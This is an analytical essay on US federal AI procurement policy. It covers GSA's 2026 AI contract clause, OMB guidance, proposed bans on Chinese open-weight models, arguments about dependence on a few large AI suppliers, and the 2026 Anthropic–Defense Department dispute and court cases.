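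| GSA clause (October 2026) | Make reasonable efforts toward factual answers and report violations and harmful changes | The vendor reports, and the government may run tests | The government can suspend the model or end the contract and recover limited costs |

Executive Order 13960 set nine principles for AI in civilian agencies, including accuracy, security and regular monitoring. OMB's memo M-24-10 turned these principles into minimum practices for AI that could affect people's safety or rights, and agencies had to include those practices in contracts. Schoemaker called the memo a strong first step but thought that two categories, safety and rights, could not capture the range of risks. He also noted that OMB had given no direction on reporting harm from AI.

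The 2025 replacements for M-24-10 and M-24-18 kept much of their method. M-25-21 replaced the two categories with a single one, high-impact AI, and still required testing before use and monitoring afterward. M-25-22 has provisions on competition and vendor lock-in, and requires contract terms that stop vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without the agency's consent. It also encourages agencies to buy American AI.

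The July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, concerns the content of a model's answers. It allows agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, that follow two "unbiased AI principles": truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In guidance that December, OMB told agencies to obtain documents such as the vendor's acceptable use policy and a summary of the model, and to give users a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Collecting documents is easier than testing every model, but it relies heavily on what the vendor chooses to disclose.

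### The GSA clause

GSA then began writing terms for its own contracts. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and covered AI systems in general. It took its definition of American AI from M-25-22 and prohibited components that non-US entities had made, developed or controlled. The government could suspend a system that failed the requirements, and MeriTalk reported that a vendor might also have to pay decommissioning costs if its system violated the unbiased AI principles.

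Contractors and civil liberties groups objected for different reasons. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, opposed the ban on foreign components. It wanted the clause to cover only AI that makes decisions or directly produces what the government has ordered, not, for example, AI features in ordinary office software. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that the draft would make AI less safe because systems would have to answer requests regardless of the risks.

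Wiley noted in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) that the draft clause did not mention vendors' standard commercial terms. GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and dropped the clause from its next contract update.

The June redraft gave vendors more protection. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA added an exception for trade secrets, a cap on decommissioning costs and a chance to fix problems before termination. GSA also limited the clause to LLMs. But Letson, Fuentes and Delmare pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026) that the terms still had to pass down the whole supply chain, including to developers with no part in the main contract.

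That was a particular problem for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download. A developer may not know that a contractor uses its model, and has little reason to accept federal terms if it isn't paid. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, called these obligations unworkable, though it welcomed a move toward judging foreign ownership by risk. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the unbiased AI principles. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

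GSA released the final text at the end of September, and it took effect on October 19. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its regulations that works as policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts.

The final clause applies when the government buys a product that handles government data and has an LLM as a material feature. It does not normally cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. Nvidia had argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA moved in that direction by applying the subcontractor terms only to subcontractors that handle government data.

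A vendor must make "reasonable efforts" to have its model give accurate, objective answers and acknowledge uncertainty. It has seven days to report a change that materially increases the model's bias, weakens its safety guardrails or worsens its performance. It has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It must also make its best efforts to vet subcontractors and keep evidence of this. The clause overrides the vendor's own terms of service and policies where they conflict with it. Such policies were also part of the dispute between Anthropic and DOD.

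The government may test models for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". It can suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the problem. If the government ends a contract for cause, the vendor is liable for decommissioning costs up to 25 percent of the affected order.

The reaction was more favorable than in the summer. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported relief that GSA had cut most of the language on unbiased AI principles, although vendors must still provide related documents and testing methods on request. Anex-Ries thought the shorter version would do much less harm but could still let an official put political pressure on a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different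 people. That makes it a poor contract standard, because a company can't reliably test its model against an undefined term the way it can check whether it owns a Hikvision camera.

Much of the clause depends on vendors' own reports and assurances, which justified only low confidence under DOD's cybersecurity rules. The right to test improves on this only if agencies use it, and many are short of the technical staff to do so. The clause also lacks the risk categories that Schoemaker recommended. It applies mainly when a tool handles government data, so a tool that summarizes meetings and one that helps decide benefits claims can fall under the same basic terms unless the agency adds stricter ones for the second.

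### Chinese open-weight models

In November 2026, a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended a ban closer to Section 889. It would bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). American companies have adopted these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. The chairs cite Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. They warned that removing the models later would take years. The effort to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment is still unfinished, which gives some support to acting early.

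The GSA clause already treats open models differently according to how much their developers disclose. Contractors do not have to pass down the requirements on foreign control for fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the model itself. The exception does not cover models whose developers publish only the weights.

Corrigan's objections to broad equipment bans suggest several problems with the House proposal, although he was not writing about AI models. A company can modify a Chinese model and sell it under another name, as camera makers sell through other brands. Smaller contractors may struggle to pay for an alternative. The risk also depends on how a model is used. One that runs on a contractor's own servers need not send data to China, although its code or advice could still be unsafe. The cost of a ban would depend heavily on whether it covered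 only the AI that contractors supply to agencies, as the GSA clause generally does, or also the tools they use in the rest of their business, as Section 889 does for cameras.

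## From 2024: dependence on a few large AI suppliers

Ruling out suppliers leaves the government with fewer to choose from, and only a few companies build the most capable AI models. From late 2024, Corrigan argued that Washington was becoming too dependent on those companies. He wrote mainly about innovation and national security, but much of his argument also applies to the government as a customer.

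### The argument against "Big AI"

Corrigan first made the case in *America goes all-in on Big AI*, an opinion article published by DefenseScoop in December 2024. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, cost so much that only a handful of companies could afford to build them. Most of those companies were cloud computing providers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, or had another large source of money. Even promising startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic had tied themselves to a cloud provider to keep up. Corrigan thought national security officials had accepted the industry's view that the future of AI lay in ever-larger models.

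He had two practical objections. Frontier models need a lot of computing power, which could make them hard to run across the government's many separate IT systems. Less powerful models could also help or threaten national security, and officials who looked only at the largest models might miss this.

Corrigan's biggest worry was that the country would lock itself into one expensive way of building AI. If the government made it cheaper to build huge models, for example by speeding up permits for data centers, companies would have less reason to look for efficient methods. Chinese developers had a strong reason to look for such methods because US export controls cut them off from the most advanced chips. He wanted the incoming Trump administration to fund research into other approaches and keep the market open through antitrust enforcement, public infrastructure and regulation. He did not suggest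 changing how agencies buy AI.

### What the 2024 memorandum said

The article responded to President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, issued in October 2024. Corrigan wrote that the memorandum focused "almost exclusively" on large frontier models. Parts of the text support him. It told agencies to consider large-scale AI when planning computing facilities. It also called for steps toward consolidated procurement of general-purpose AI, so that several agencies could share tools and benefit from the "economies of scale offered by frontier AI models".

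But Corrigan left out the memorandum's other provisions on purchasing. It ordered DOD and the Director of National Intelligence to set up a working group on buying AI, which had 210 days to recommend changes to federal rules. Its aims included simplifying the process so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete, and promoting interoperability, which lets products from different vendors work together. Flagg and Corrigan had wanted similar changes in 2021. The memorandum also told the National Science Foundation to share computing power with universities, nonprofits and independent researchers.

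Corrigan also overstated what one passage in the memorandum required. He wrote that officials had called on agencies to mitigate risks to "technological platforms or institutions with the requisite scale" to develop frontier models. In the memorandum, the quoted phrase is one of five topics that an economic assessment of the AI industry "could include". The assessment was to end in policy recommendations, and these might well have favored large developers, but the memorandum did not order agencies to protect them.

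The memorandum's definition of a frontier model also weakens his argument. The definition is based on performance in benchmarks and similar tests, not on size, so a small, cheap model that performed near the cutting edge would qualify. An agency can therefore buy frontier models without committing to the most expensive way of making them. The risk of lock-in is greater when the government pays for facilities designed around very large models.

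### Scale and efficiency since 2024

Corrigan wrote that the strategy of building ever-larger models "may be running out of track" and that many experts thought current techniques were reaching their limits. Frontier models have improved greatly since then. An agency that avoided them because it expected progress to stall would have missed most of those gains.

The reasons for the improvement support Corrigan's argument better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, credited algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities. Efficient methods mattered a great deal, as Corrigan had expected. But he had also expected established companies to have little reason to develop them, and Anthropic is one of the leading developers. Kaplan was describing only one company's experience. He also still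 called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a newcomer needs computing power as well as efficient methods.

Corrigan had already become more cautious by May 2025. He noted that new techniques, which use more computing power while a model works on an answer, suggested the industry would keep relying heavily on computing.

### The government as a customer

That observation comes from a longer report, *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), about how large technology companies might use their power over the AI market. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together control about two-thirds of the global cloud market, and the vast majority of commercial AI developers depend on at least one of them. The three companies also sell AI models and control many of the places where customers find them, such as cloud marketplaces and office software.

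DOD has had similar problems with its large prime contractors, which fell behind commercial companies in many areas of technology. DOD leaders have said that concentration can also weaken their bargaining position and restrict access to key components. Corrigan thought the same could happen with AI. Unlike companies that build destroyers, however, which have few customers besides governments, AI companies have a huge commercial market. This gives them a reason to keep improving even if DOD buys little, but also makes it easier for them to give up a military contract.

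A second risk is that many organizations will fail at once. In July 2024, a fault at the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike disabled computers at airports, hospitals and government agencies. In an interview the following June, published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on ‘Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition’* (2025), Corrigan said that many agencies require more than one cloud provider for certain programs to make those programs more resilient. A second provider helps when the first goes down, but it would not help if an agency ran the same faulty model on both clouds.

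Model suppliers can also raise prices or change their terms of use. Developers who have built products on a model must then accept the change or pay to switch. Corrigan was writing about private developers, but an agency that builds a service on a commercial model is in much the same position.

His report proposes three goals for policymakers.

| Goal | Main measures discussed | Role given to federal purchasing |
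|---|---|---|
| More competition among computing providers | Rules to make clouds interoperable, bans on fees for moving data out, a government-run cloud | None |
| Fairer competition among developers of models and applications | Separating cloud businesses from their parent companies, research on small models, data portability | Support for open models |
| Open distribution platforms | Rules against bundling products and against platforms favoring their own | None |

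Corrigan therefore gives purchasing only a small role. He lists procurement among the tools available to policymakers and suggests, in a single sentence, that federal procurement programs and grants could support open models. He does not explain which models agencies should buy or what terms they should demand, and he proposed nothing more on the subject in the interview. Agencies could put some of his ideas into their own contracts without a new law, for example by refusing to pay fees for moving their data to another cloud, though he did not propose this.

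### The case for large companies

Opponents of this kind of policy argue that only large companies have the resources to keep the United States ahead of China, so the government should not burden them with antitrust cases and regulation. Corrigan partly agreed. He thought large companies were better equipped to compete abroad, and that American leadership in AI would almost certainly suffer if they declined. In the interview, he saw some merit in the view that OpenAI had needed Microsoft's money to stay in business, since its models were very expensive to run and it had no proven way to make a profit.

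Corrigan replies that protected companies become complacent. His main example is Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T. AT&T's telephone monopoly helped pay for work that led to semiconductors and lasers, but the company kept some inventions off the market, including the answering machine, because it feared they would hurt its business. In 1956, an antitrust settlement made AT&T license more than 7,800 patents for free. Economists later found that this increased follow-on innovation outside telecommunications by 15 percent. Corrigan also points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that surprised American developers with a more efficient approach. He adds that even if a large AI company were broken up, much of its ability to develop AI would remain in the economy.

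The Bell Labs example also partly supports the other side, since the monopoly helped fund the inventions that the settlement later released. It is better evidence for sharing existing technology than for the idea that smaller rivals would have invented it. Corrigan himself cites research showing that too much competition can reduce innovation because companies no longer earn enough to invest. But an agency has an easier choice than an antitrust regulator, because it can buy from a large company and keep a second supplier ready.

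### Lock-in rules and one-dollar deals

OMB's 2025 purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, addresses dependence on vendors more directly than Corrigan does. It warns agencies against costly dependence on a single vendor and tells them to consider data portability and long-term interoperability when they buy. It also encourages contract terms on transferring knowledge, moving data and models, and making prices clear. If an agency can't move its data to another vendor, the current one has a large advantage when the contract is up for renewal. Portability makes switching easier, but the agency still has to test the new model, connect it to other systems and authorize it.

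GSA's OneGov program has made it much cheaper to start using AI. In the August 2025 deals, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products for $1, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. Agencies could compare several leading models at almost no cost, and GSA could use competition among the three companies as leverage in negotiations.

But a small company would struggle to match such low prices, and an agency can't use them to estimate what the service will cost in the long run. Staff may come to rely on a chatbot before their agency has to pay full price. Corrigan made the related point that individual users become less likely to switch as an AI system adapts to them. The discounts do not prove lock-in; a better test will be what the companies charge at renewal and whether agencies that dislike the new price leave.

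### The dispute between Anthropic and DOD

In 2026, Anthropic and DOD fell out over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. This account of the negotiations follows the facts that the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. DOD had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company one of its four large AI agreements. Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how DOD used the model.

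That fall, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a DOD platform. DOD told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible. Hegseth did not want a vendor to have a veto over DOD. In January 2026, he ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

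On February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in a meeting with Anthropic but said that DOD had many other vendors. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he warned, DOD would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then directed DOD to apply the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

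Anthropic's leverage came from the quality of its product and how long it would take to replace. DOD canceled Anthropic's contracts and began removing Claude, but required the company to keep providing the model for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. DOD officials kept negotiating after the announcement and told the company that "we are very close here". The 18 months of vetting suggest that a replacement without a clearance could have taken much longer than six months to introduce.

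DOD had other suppliers, which gave it the kind of bargaining power that Corrigan hoped competition would provide. It also had powers that ordinary customers lack. The ban on contractors was especially dangerous for Anthropic because the company relied on others for computing power and distribution, as Corrigan had noted in 2025, and its partners Amazon and Google also do business with the military.

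DOD used a rarely invoked supply chain law when it could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels, according to *Notice & Comment*, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog.

### Two court cases

Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief that DOD had applied the supply chain label under two different laws, so the company had to challenge it in two courts.

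The California case concerned a law specific to military purchasing, along with the president's order and the ban on contractors. On August 27, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process before acting, and that Hegseth's decision to apply the label violated the law he had relied on. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, but argued that it could not trust Anthropic. The court held that DOD could choose another vendor but could not impose such broad penalties.

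The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. A panel upheld the label 2–1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility and that Hegseth had not exceeded his powers under the act or the Constitution.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the label under the supply chain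 act stands, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

This act is part of the legislation that created the Federal Acquisition Security Council. Corrigan had favored the council partly because companies could contest its decisions. DOD acted under its own authority, without an order from the council, and treated the matter as urgent, so the exclusion took effect immediately and Anthropic had to contest it afterward.

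### The 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, while both cases were pending. The memorandum replaced Biden's and criticized earlier administrations for allowing "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It directed national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models widely available "without delay" and to use suppliers "large and small". It gave DOD and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement processes to bring in models from multiple vendors quickly.

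This partly answers Corrigan's concerns, because an agency with several suppliers would have alternatives if one failed or raised its prices. But if their frontier models all depend on the same few cloud companies, the suppliers could still share a point of failure.

NSPM-11 also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The GSA clause only requires vendors to report certain harmful changes. Requiring prior approval would protect a military unit from losing a tool during an operation, but it could also delay a vendor's fix for a dangerous fault. The rule alone would not have settled the Anthropic dispute, which began over what the contract allowed. Anthropic had no back door to interfere with Claude once DOD had deployed it.

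Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act in ways inconsistent with these policies, including subcontractors. This gives the government more bargaining power but could leave it with fewer suppliers. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year when national security requires them, so a company whose model the government cannot quickly replace would keep some leverage.
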